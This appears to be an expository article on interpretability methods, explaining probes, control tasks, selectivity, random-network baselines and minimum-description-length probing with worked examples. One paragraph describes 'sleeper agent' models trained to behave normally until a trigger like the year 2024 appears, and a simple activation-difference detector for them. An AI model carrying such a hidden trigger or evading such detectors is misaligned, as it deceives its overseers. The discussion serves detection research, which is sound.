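# Separating what a model computes from what a trained interpretability tool adds

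## What a trained tool can contribute to its own reading

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network gets from its input to its output, and many of its tools are themselves trained. A researcher records the numbers a network computes while it processes some text, pairs them with known answers, and trains a second model to predict the answers from the numbers. When that second model later classifies a statement as false, or a chatbot's user as a teenager, its output may depend on something the network computed or on something the second model learned during its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised this problem for grammar in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. If a classifier can identify each word's part of speech from a network's internal numbers, the network may represent grammar, or the classifier may just have learned the task.

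### The target model and the tool

The network under study is the target model. Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry a vector of numbers for each token up through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer and token position is an activation. A layer adds its output to this vector rather than replacing it, and the running total is known as the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

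$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream just after the attention term has gone in. Attention mostly moves information between token positions. The MLP, a small network that works on each position separately, mostly transforms what is there and retrieves facts. If you unroll the equation, the stream at any layer equals the original token embedding plus everything the layers below have written. The embedding stays in that sum unless some later layer writes a vector that cancels it. So an activation halfway up the stack is partly result and partly leftover input, and a tool can draw on either.

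The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes the target model as a function f from inputs x to outputs y, with activation f_l(x) at layer l. The tool is a separate function g from f_l(x) to some property z. It is trained after the model, and this training changes g but not f.

Six kinds of trained tool appear below. A probe is a classifier that predicts a property, such as part of speech or truth, from an activation. A learned lens translates a middle-layer activation into a guess at the next token, and is trained to bring that guess closer to the model's final prediction. Ablation replaces a component's activation with another value to measure what the component contributes, and in a fitted ablation an optimiser chooses that value. An alignment map is a learned transformation that matches parts of the network to the variables of a hypothesised algorithm, so that an experimenter can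 swap one variable's value and see whether the network behaves as the algorithm would. A sparse dictionary, usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE), rebuilds each activation from a few of its many learned directions, which researchers then try to name. A verbaliser is a language model that describes another model's activations in words or answers questions about them.

### Four claims that one score may seem to support

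Suppose a probe on layer 20 distinguishes true statements from false ones 95% of the time. Someone might conclude that the activations contain information about whether a statement is true, that this information is easy to extract, that the model uses it, or that the probe's output will predict something the model does. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that information about a label is present in an activation. An activation can't contain more information about a label than the input that produced it, and it contains just as much if it preserves the whole input. Hewitt and Liang point out that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from a lossless encoding. Presence is therefore easy to establish for a property that the text itself determines.

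How easily a tool can extract information is more informative than whether the information is present, because it depends on the form the information takes. An encrypted letter contains everything the plain letter does but is harder to read. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes probing as an attempt to quantify this ease. But ease depends on the class of tools and the amount of training data, so the result partly reflects the experimenter's choices.

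Neither claim establishes that the model uses the information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found, on synthetic data, that models encode linguistic properties even when the task does not need them. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives a clearer example in two-layer transformers that process nested brackets. Probes could recover nesting depth and distance from the activations, yet deleting the directions those probes relied on had almost no effect on performance. Masking only the attention link to the bracket at the top of the stack made performance collapse. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studied a deeper model's representation of its conversation partner's expertise. This representation was easiest to read at layer 8, but altering it there had no effect. Alterations began to matter only near layer 36.

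A model can also rely on activations that probes decode poorly, so a weak probe score doesn't prove that a site is unused. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in vision transformers that count objects, swapping middle-layer activations could flip the model's answer, even though probes recovered little information about the count from those activations.

To show that the model uses a property, someone has to change the activation and watch the output, but this test also has limitations. If removing the property changes nothing, the model may hold a second copy, as Barez and colleagues warn. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, add that when an experimenter ablates attention heads, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. They also distinguish causal relevance from causal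 role, since an effect on the output shows that a component matters but not what it does.

A tool can predict a model's behavior without showing what the model computes. The standard example is a detector for a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt, such as the year 2024. Barez and colleagues describe this detector, which takes very little work to build. Its designers averaged the activations for a "yes" and for a "no" to questions like whether the model is doing something dangerous, subtracted one average from the other, and scored new inputs along the resulting direction. The detector reached an AUROC above 99%, which means that a randomly chosen triggered input outscored a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99% of the time. The designers' explanation is that triggered and untriggered activations lie so far apart that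 many directions would separate them. The detector is therefore a useful alarm for this model, but its accuracy gives no reason to think that the model uses that particular direction, or that the alarm would work on a model whose two states lie closer together.

### Where a correct answer can come from

A readout that gets the answer right must have got it from somewhere, and there are five candidates.

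Researchers usually hope that a trained tool's reading reflects the model's own computation. Othello-GPT, the subject of *Emergent World Representations* (2022), is a good place to look for this. This small transformer receives only the list of moves in a game of Othello and learns to predict legal next moves. A move can flip discs far across the board, so the list doesn't directly show the position at move 30, which has to be worked out from the moves.

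But the activation may simply preserve the input text, and part of an Othello position follows directly from the list of moves. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measures how well the input alone predicts such labels by training classifiers on plain descriptions of it, without activations. A classifier that knew which player had placed each disc, but never simulated a flip, labelled squares as black, white or empty with an accuracy of 0.80. A linear probe on Othello-GPT's activations reached 0.74 on the same labels. That is above chance (0.46), but because the classifier did better without activations, the probe's score gives no evidence that the model computes the board. Garg also tested probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations. They scored 0.94 to 0.98, and a classifier trained on the words of the conversation scored 0.92 to 0.98.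 The conversations were role-plays written to reveal those attributes, so the scores don't show whether the model represents its user.

A tool with enough adjustable parameters can also learn the task for itself or memorise the answers. Control tasks, which assign random labels to the same inputs, measure this. Flexible alignment maps raise the same worry. Barez and colleagues cite a result in which a complex enough map matched even a randomly initialised network to the algorithm under test.

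Training labels cause a subtler problem. They specify the intended distinction only through examples, so the tool can learn any regularity that tracks the labels in those examples. Garg found that, in a dataset of true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger, a classifier given only the wording predicted truth with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99. A probe trained and tested on such data could score almost perfectly without detecting anything that should be called truth.

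A trained tool can also contribute knowledge it had before it was fitted to activations. A linear probe has no such knowledge, but a verbaliser is a language model that already contains many facts. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that mentions a person named Alice. When asked which country Alice comes from, the verbaliser might find the country in the target model's activation, or it might recover only her name and supply the country from its own stored knowledge. The second route is a case of text inversion, and the answer looks the same either way.

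### A worked example: exclusive or

A small example that can be checked by hand illustrates the capacity problem. Suppose a target model takes in two bits, a and b, and stores them on separate coordinates, so its activation is (a, b). It does nothing else with them. A researcher wants to know whether the model represents "a XOR b", which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1.

A linear probe computes a score s(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b + c and answers 1 when the score is positive. To be right on all four inputs it needs s(0,1) and s(1,0) to be positive and s(0,0) and s(1,1) to be zero or negative. But

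$$s(0,1) + s(1,0) = w_1 + w_2 + 2c = s(0,0) + s(1,1)$$

and the left side would have to be positive while the right side is not. No choice of weights works. The best a linear probe can do is three inputs out of four, for example by answering "a or b".

Adding one hidden layer with two units lets the probe solve the problem. Each unit passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Kang's lecture slides, *L2 deep feedforward networks*, give weights that work. The units compute h₁ = max(0, a + b) and h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1), and the output is h₁ − 2h₂.

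| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ | a XOR b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The probe is right every time, about a quantity the target model never computed. The XOR comes into existence inside the probe.

Suppose one model's activation holds only two bits, (a, b), while a second model also computes their XOR and stores it on a third coordinate, giving (a, b, a XOR b). A nonlinear probe with two hidden units can predict a XOR b with 100% accuracy on either model, because it can compute XOR from a and b itself. A probe trained on the second model might read the third coordinate, compute the answer from a and b, or mix the two, and its accuracy would be 100% in every case. The nonlinear probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the model computes XOR. A linear probe does distinguish the two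 models, because it gets at most 75% on the first and 100% on the second. But its accuracy doesn't show that later layers use the third coordinate. To test that, an experimenter would have to overwrite the coordinate and see whether the output changes.

A nonlinear probe trained on Othello-GPT probably did part of the computation it seemed to find in the model. In the original study, linear probes for black, white and empty squares had an error rate of 20.4%, while probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7%. This suggested that the model stored the board in a nonlinear form. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, found that the model instead tracks whether each disc belongs to the player about to move. Since the model plays both sides, "mine" means black on odd moves and white on even ones. A disc's colour is therefore an XOR of whether it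 is "mine" and whose turn it is, and Nanda speculates that the nonlinear probe extracted those two features and combined them itself. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes trained on "mine" and "yours" labels had accuracies from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% at the last, against about 75% for colour labels. Nanda also flipped the sign of the activation along the new direction, and the model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. He did this only in case studies and calls it the weakest part of his investigation, but it is evidence that the model uses this representation, which probe accuracy alone can't show.

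### What an experimenter can vary

To find out where an answer came from, an experimenter can vary the labels, the target model, the tool's freedom or the input, and see whether the score changes.

Training the tool on random labels measures what it can fit without help from the model. There are sixteen ways to assign a 0 or a 1 to the four inputs of the XOR example. The two-unit probe can fit all sixteen, so its perfect score on XOR gives no information about the model. A linear probe can fit only fourteen from the inputs alone, all except XOR and its negation, so its success on the three-coordinate model is evidence about what the model computes.

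Replacing the target model, usually with one that has the same architecture but untrained weights, removes whatever the original learned. It doesn't remove the input, because an untrained network still passes along much of its text. It also doesn't detect a tool that performs only the last step of the computation. In *Emergent World Representations*, nonlinear probes on a randomised Othello network had error rates of about 26%, so the trained network was clearly supplying something. The control could not show whether that was the colours themselves or only information from which the probe could compute them.

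Giving the tool fewer parameters or less training data limits how much it can compute on its own. If its score then drops, the tool may have been computing the property itself, or the model may hold the property in a form that simple tools cannot read. Some researchers defend complex probes for this second reason. A third explanation applied in the Othello case, where the linear probe failed because the experimenters were looking for the wrong property.

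Changing the input can test for preserved text and for shortcuts in the labels. One test gives the tool's task to a reader that sees only the text. Another trains the tool on one kind of text and tests it on a different kind, where the old wording no longer helps. Garg did both for the truth probes. The text classifier, trained on the statements about numbers, fell to 0.49, which is chance, when tested on statements about Spanish–English translation. The published probes reached 0.97 on the same test, so they must have been using something other than the wording of the number statements.

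## Random labels and random networks as baselines for probes

Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech. "The", for example, is always a determiner. A probe can therefore do well at part-of-speech tagging without finding any grammar in an activation, as long as it can recognise which word the activation came from and has learned that word's usual tag. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) found that a lookup table that gives each word its most frequent tag in the training data is right 89.9% of the time on newspaper text. A probe with 97% accuracy may therefore get most of its score by memorising such a table. Hewitt and Liang designed the control task to measure how well a probe can do this.

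### Building a control task

The construction relies on the difference between a word type, which is an entry in the vocabulary, and a word token, which is one occurrence of that word in a text. Hewitt and Liang start from a corpus in which each token has one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For every type v they draw a tag C(v) at random, using the tags' real frequencies so that common tags stay common. "Run" might come out as a preposition. They then relabel the corpus so that each token gets its type's random tag, whatever the context:

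$$f_{\text{control}}(x_1, \dots, x_T) = (C(x_1), \dots, C(x_T))$$

A new probe of the same design trains on the same activations with these labels, and its accuracy on held-out sentences gives the selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real tags} - \text{accuracy on random tags}$$

Most words in the held-out sentences also appear in training, so a probe that has memorised the label assigned to each training word can score very high. Its accuracy is limited to the share of test tokens whose word type occurred in training, plus any correct guesses on the rest.

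The labels have to be random so that nothing about a word's grammar or meaning predicts them and the probe has to learn each word's label separately. The labels also need structure, meaning that every occurrence of a word gets the same label. If each occurrence had its own random label, nothing learned in training would carry over to the test sentences, and every probe would score at chance however much it could memorise.

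Some recent work uses random labels without any structure that carries over to unseen examples. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled the labels of a three-way probe on 13 language models, and average accuracy fell to 0.332, from between 0.69 and 0.91 with the real labels. The paper presents this as evidence that the probe isn't simply separating arbitrary classes. But any probe, whatever its size, should score about a third on unseen examples with shuffled labels, so the test could reveal a leak between training and test data but not a probe that memorises. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of vision-language models, gave each question in a benchmark its own random answer letter and reported selectivities above 25 points. With four possible letters and held-out questions, this selectivity is just accuracy above chance.

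A control's random labels should follow whatever a probe could most easily memorise in the data, which need not be word type. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Early positions in the reasoning succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. The control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label. A second control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. This preserves each position's success rate, which is all a probe can learn from it.

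### What the ELMo probes could memorise

Hewitt and Liang tested their method on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two stacked layers of LSTM, a kind of network that processes a sentence one word at a time. ELMo does this in both directions. They probed the first layer, training on about 40,000 sentences. The results for part-of-speech tagging, in percent, were:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
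|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes are within 0.1 points of each other on the real tags but differ by as much as 22 points on random tags. Shrinking the single hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowers accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12.2 on the random ones, so the extra units hardly helped the probe predict the real tags. Even the linear probe learned random tags for most of the text, so choosing a linear probe doesn't rule out memorising.

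Hewitt and Liang also built a control for syntax. In dependency edge prediction, the probe predicts each word's grammatical parent, such as the noun that an adjective modifies. For the control, they randomly assigned each word type one of three rules, which made its parent the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last word. The simplest probe for this task is bilinear, scoring each pair of words with a single matrix. They ran every probe with and without dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes.

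| Probe | Real | Control | Selectivity | Real, with dropout | Control, with dropout | Selectivity, with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 1.3 |

(The paper's running text gives 16.7 as the selectivity of the bilinear probe without regularisation. According to its table, that is the figure with dropout, and 6.6 is the one without.)

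Here the larger probes are more accurate, by three to five points, but they also memorise more. After Hewitt and Liang tuned each probe for selectivity, the one with two hidden layers was still more accurate than the bilinear probe, at 92.8 to 91.0. They conclude that ELMo's activations contain some information about syntax that a bilinear probe cannot extract. Someone who always picked the most selective probe would miss this information.

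Dropout made the bilinear and linear probes more selective but did little for the others. On part-of-speech tagging, it lowered selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1 for the probe with one hidden layer and from 4.2 to 3.4 for the probe with two. This is probably because dropout is meant to close the gap between training and test accuracy, and memorising each word's label creates no such gap when the same words appear in the test sentences. Small hidden layers and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, did increase selectivity at some settings. Training on fewer sentences did too, but it was only useful for tagging because it badly hurt accuracy on dependencies.

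### Why untrained networks score well

A control task keeps the network and randomises the labels. A year earlier, Zhang and Bowman instead kept the real labels and trained probes on an LSTM network whose weights were still at their random starting values. Their probes had one hidden layer of 1,000 units, and they trained them on varying amounts of labelled text. The table gives tagging accuracy in percent.

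| What the tagger used | All labelled sentences | 1% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table of each word's commonest tag | 89.9 | 81.8 |
| Untrained network, word embeddings | 90.2 | 79.1 |
| Untrained network, first LSTM layer | 93.7 | 74.5 |
| Language model trained on 63 million sentences, best layer | 96.9 | 94.8 |

When the probe is trained on all the labels, training the network on language modelling seems to add about three points to the probe's accuracy. An untrained network gives each word a random vector, but the same word always gets the same vector, so a probe can learn to recognise it. That explains the 90.2% on the embeddings, which is about what the lookup table scores. The LSTM layer then mixes in the neighbouring words using fixed random weights. Its activations therefore depend on both the word and its context, and a probe with enough examples can learn which combinations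 go with which tags. This adds another 3.5 points, even though the network has learned no grammar.

Zhang and Bowman checked this explanation by training probes to identify a neighbouring word from an activation. Probes on the untrained network did better than probes on any trained one. Training had evidently made the activations less informative about the exact words and more informative about grammar. The 1% column also fits this explanation, because a few hundred sentences contain too few word combinations to memorise. The untrained LSTM layer falls below the lookup table, while the trained model loses only two points. The measured benefit of training therefore grows from about 3 points to about 20 when the probe gets less data.

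*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this baseline into a statistical test. A single random network may be unusually good or bad, so the researchers trained probes on 100 random reinitialisations of a model and tested whether the pretrained model beat that distribution. In one experiment they randomised only the transformer blocks and kept the trained embeddings, which separates what the layers add from what the embeddings already contain. A linear probe for spatial information explained about 38% of the variance at the last randomised layer, less than on the embeddings alone. With the pretrained layers, it explained slightly more than on the embeddings. Comparing the probe only with random guessing would have attributed all the variance it explained to the layers, including the part already explained by the embeddings.

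Random networks can also serve as the baseline where a control task is hard to build. *Probing Classifiers* notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is unclear how to extend them to whole sentences. Aduah and Meyer (2025) faced this problem with six languages in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*. They built a control task for parts of speech, and selectivity was positive at every layer for all the languages except Igbo. But a named entity can span several words, and the topic of a news article doesn't belong to any one word. So for entities they subtracted the score on a randomly reinitialised copy of each model, and for topics they compared against an untrained LSTM.

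Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied the same idea to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. The methods they tested weren't trained on activations, but a map can still come from the image rather than from the network. They replaced a classifier's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and compared the maps before and after. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did not, however much of the network was random. The unchanged maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Such problems were hard to catch by eye. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, although the signed values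 no longer correlated with the original map.

They also retrained the classifier on shuffled labels and checked whether the maps changed. A control task instead retrains only the probe and leaves the target model unchanged. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) still lists failures of these checks among the common problems of such methods.

### When the two baselines disagree

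Hewitt and Liang used both baselines to compare ELMo's layers. Earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech slightly better from the first layer than from the second, which suggested that the first layer represents them better. The untrained network was an LSTM with random weights on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings.

| Activations | Linear: real tags | Linear: random tags | Linear: selectivity | One hidden layer: real tags | One hidden layer: selectivity |
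|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

With the linear probe, layer 1 is 0.6 points more accurate than layer 2, but layer 2 is 5.4 points more selective. If the random-weights baseline were the only comparison, layer 2 would seem to contribute almost nothing, since its accuracy is 0.3 points above the untrained network's with one probe and 0.1 below it with the other. Hewitt and Liang instead suggest that word identity is easy to read from the untrained network and layer 1 but harder to read from layer 2, so a probe on layer 2 has to get its accuracy from something else.

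This is plausible, but the reversal comes entirely from accuracy on the control task. Layer 2 is slightly worse on real tags and six points worse on random ones. That makes it less likely that its accuracy comes from a word table, but it doesn't show that layer 2 represents grammar better. The pattern also doesn't hold for every probe. On dependency edges, the bilinear probe's selectivity is 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2, although the paper's text describes layer 2's advantage as consistent across all probes.

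### Two objections to the control task

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need baselines but think this one is badly built. In real English "love" can be a noun or a verb, and context decides. In the control task it is always one or the other. Fixing one label per type removes the ambiguity that makes tagging hard, and drawing the labels at random leaves a task that doesn't resemble language. The ideal solver for it is a lookup table with no learned parameters, which returns a word's training label if it has one and the commonest label otherwise. Its accuracy is

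$$1 - (\text{share of unseen words}) \times (\text{error rate of always guessing the commonest tag})$$

A solver that memorised each training word's random label and guessed the most common tag for unseen words would score about 97.4% (1 − 0.03 × 0.87) if 3% of test tokens were unseen and that tag covered 13% of tokens. Selectivity penalises a probe for coming close to this accuracy on random labels. Pimentel and colleagues question the penalty, because knowing a language consists partly of memorising its words.

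They are right that the control differs from the real task, but how much this matters depends on the property. Parts of speech are mostly fixed by the word, as the 89.9% lookup score shows, so the control reproduces most of what a tagger has to do. Other properties depend far more on context. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes at 19 points during the training of two Pythia language models. For the length of a word's dependency link and its depth in the parse tree, selectivity was negative at all 19 points, because memorising a random label per word was easier than working out the syntax. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, so something relevant was developing, even though the negative scores, read literally, would mean that the models never represented either property. The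 sign of a selectivity score therefore means little for a property that depends on context, though a change in the score may still be informative.

For statistics of word sequences, the researchers in the same study put different sequences in the training and test sets, so memorised values didn't help on the test set. The control probes did worse than guessing the average, so selectivity was higher than the real probe's own score.

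The objection to penalising memorisation is weaker for tagging. If the probe needed to memorise to do the real task, shrinking it should lower its accuracy, but cutting it from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. The objection is somewhat stronger for dependencies, where restraining the probe with one hidden layer lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. Pimentel and colleagues would use the most accurate probe available in both cases, for information-theoretic reasons that are best discussed with description length.

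Hewitt and Liang and Pimentel and colleagues also interpret the same errors differently. The probe with 1,000 units often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, but the corpus labels it singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe detected a plural ending and a proper name separately and combined them itself, much as the probe in the XOR example combined two bits. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe makes fewer errors overall, so the linear probe must mislead more often.

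Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, raise a more serious problem. Hewitt and Liang say that only the probe itself can learn a control task, since the labels are random. If so, control accuracy should be about the same on any network. Li and colleagues trained probes on GPT-2, a 12-layer transformer, and on a copy with all its weights reset. They also tried a different kind of tool, in which GPT-2 itself gives the answer and the only trained part is a prefix of 200 artificial tokens in front of the text. The accuracies for parts of speech, in percent, were:

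| Tool | Real tags, pretrained | Random tags, pretrained | Real tags, reset | Random tags, reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Control accuracy fell by 13 to 67 points for all three, so it clearly depends on the network as well as the probe. The network matters because a probe has to identify the word from the activation before it can look up the word's random label in its table, and the activation determines how easy that is.

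The algebra contains the same gap. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend control tasks by working out what they measure when the score is the probe's loss rather than its accuracy. Write T for the true labels, C for the control labels and R for the activations. H is the uncertainty in a set of labels, I is the information that the activations carry about them, and KL is how far a probe falls short of the best possible prediction from R. Then

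$$\text{loss}_C - \text{loss}_T = I(T;R) - I(C;R) + [H(C) - H(T)] + [KL_C - KL_T]$$

Zhu and Rudzicz treat I(C;R) as a constant, reasoning that random labels are independent of the activations. The difference then tracks I(T;R), the quantity of interest, as long as the probe fits both tasks about equally well. But when the word determines each label and the activations encode the word, the labels and activations aren't independent, so I(C;R) can be large and can differ between networks.

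The direction of the effect also varies. Li and colleagues found lower control accuracy on their reset network, while Hewitt and Liang found higher control accuracy on their untrained LSTM than on either layer of ELMo. Differences in setup probably explain this. The LSTM was shallow and used trained word embeddings, whereas the reset GPT-2 had random weights throughout, and 12 layers of them are likely to make a word's identity harder to recover.

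The two baselines rank the trained prefix differently. It is the worst of the three tools by selectivity on the pretrained model, with 19.80 points against 24.43 and 40.81, but the best by its score on the reset model, because there it barely beats always guessing the most common tag. Li and colleagues trust the second result and conclude that prompting learns little on its own. However, a prefix works by steering the network it is attached to, and a random network can't be steered to do much. The prefix and the pretrained GPT-2 together learned random labels well enough to get 74% of tokens right. The score on the reset model therefore understates how much the prefix can memorise when it is attached to a working language model.

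### What selectivity still shows

These results support a narrower use of selectivity than its inventors proposed. It works best for comparing probes on the same activations, where any difference in control accuracy comes from the probes. If two probes are equally accurate on the real task but one is much worse at memorising, a word table is a less likely explanation for that probe's success. This is a good reason to prefer the 10-unit probe on ELMo to the 1,000-unit one. Low selectivity means only that the experiment can't exclude memorisation, not that the activations lack the property. Comparisons between layers or between models are weaker evidence, because how easily a probe can recognise words also varies between them. Reporting both accuracies is more informative than reporting only the difference.

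Barez and colleagues overstate the case when they write that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property. A control task measures only memorising, and a 10-unit probe that is poor at storing word tables can still combine features that the model keeps apart, as in the XOR example. Random labels also don't reveal shortcuts in the real ones, such as wording that differs between the true and false statements in a dataset. A probe that relies on the wording will do well on the real labels and badly on the random ones, and so look highly selective. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to detect whether a model has seen a benchmark's questions before. Because of such shortcuts, it requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that anyone can build from surface differences between the two sets of questions, in addition to the random labels.

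## Description length and matched probe capacity

Pimentel and colleagues recommend the most accurate probe available because they treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which seeing an activation reduces uncertainty about a label. For labels T and activations R, it is

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(T | R) is what remains after seeing the activation. Nobody can compute the second term directly, but a probe's expected loss can't fall below it. Subtracting the loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view a large probe can't mislead by learning the task, because learning the task is how it measures the information.

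The same mathematics makes the measurement nearly pointless. By the data-processing inequality, computing something from a variable can't add information about anything else. The activations R are computed from a sentence S, so I(T;S) is at least I(T;R). Pimentel and colleagues then assume that a network never gives two different sentences the same activations, which is a mild assumption when the activations are continuous vectors. In principle someone could then recover the sentence from the activations, so I(T;R) is also at least I(T;S), and the two are equal. BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, therefore holds exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does. The same is true of any other network that keeps sentences distinct, trained or not, so a perfect probe would measure a fact about English. According to *Probing artificial neural networks*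 (2021), neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". A good enough decoder could identify objects from retinal signals, but that wouldn't mean that the retina recognises objects.

Pimentel and colleagues' own results show that probes are imperfect in practice. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context. In theory BERT's activations can't be less informative, but in six of eleven languages the part-of-speech probes extracted no more information from BERT than from fastText. In Turkish the probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty per word with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. BERT's activations contained the information, but the probes couldn't learn to extract it from the available training data. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field needed a definition of how easy information is to extract.

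Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, later proposed their own measure of what a learner with a limited number of labelled examples can extract, and they plot it as the number of examples grows. For such a learner, processing a sentence can either add information or hurt. With very little data, BERT's large vectors led the learner to overfit, and it predicted labels worse than it would have from the labels' overall frequencies.

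### Paying for the labels and the probe

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction in bits. Suppose Alice has a set of activations and their labels, while Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label costs −log₂ p bits. A confident correct prediction is cheap (0.15 bits at p = 0.9) and a coin flip costs one bit. Over the whole dataset the cost is

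$$L_p = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

which is the loss that probes ordinarily minimise. Without a probe, each of K possible labels costs log₂ K bits.

But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe. If sending it didn't add to the description length, she could store all the labels in its weights and send nothing else. So the description length has to account for the probe, and Voita and Titov calculate it in two ways.

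The variational code charges for the weights directly. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a prior α, a probability distribution over weights. Sending m weights exactly, to a precision of ε each, would cost about −log₂(α(θ)εᵐ) bits. This is hopeless for neural networks. A probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on ELMo has about two million weights, so even one bit per weight would come to 2,000 kilobits. But most weights don't need to be exact. The variational code replaces each weight with a distribution β, which is wide where the value barely matters, and charges only for how far β departs from the prior:

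$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\big[L_{p_\theta}\big]$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the probe, and the second is the number needed to describe the labels, averaged over weights θ drawn from β. A weight whose distribution stays the same as the prior adds no bits. With bell-shaped distributions, halving the width of a weight's already narrow distribution adds about one bit. Training minimises the sum, so a weight stays precise only if its precision saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the probe.

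The online code never sends the weights. Alice and Bob agree on a probe design, a random seed and a training procedure. Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels at full price. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to send the next block more cheaply. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the labels run out:

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{k=2}^{S} L_{p_{k-1}}(B_k)$$

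Here $L_{p_{k-1}}(B_k)$ is the cost of the labels in the k-th of S blocks, using the probe trained on all the blocks before it.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 two-way labels in blocks of 100, 300 and 600.

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Real task, bits per label | Real task, total | Control task, bits per label | Control task, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | nothing | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
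| Next 300 | 100 labels | 0.4 | 120 | 0.95 | 285 |
| Last 600 | 400 labels | 0.2 | 120 | 0.7 | 420 |
| All 1,000 | | | 340 | | 805 |

Sending the labels without a probe would take 1,000 bits. On the real task, the probe can find most of the pattern from 100 examples. On the control task, the labels are random, so the first 100 examples help only when the same words appear again.

Now suppose that a final probe, trained on all 1,000 labels, fits either task with a loss of 0.1 bits per label. The tasks look equally easy if judged by that loss alone. Voita and Titov subtract the final probe's total loss from the online codelength to estimate how many bits it takes to describe the probe, which here is 240 for the real task and 705 for the control.

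### What the codes show on ELMo

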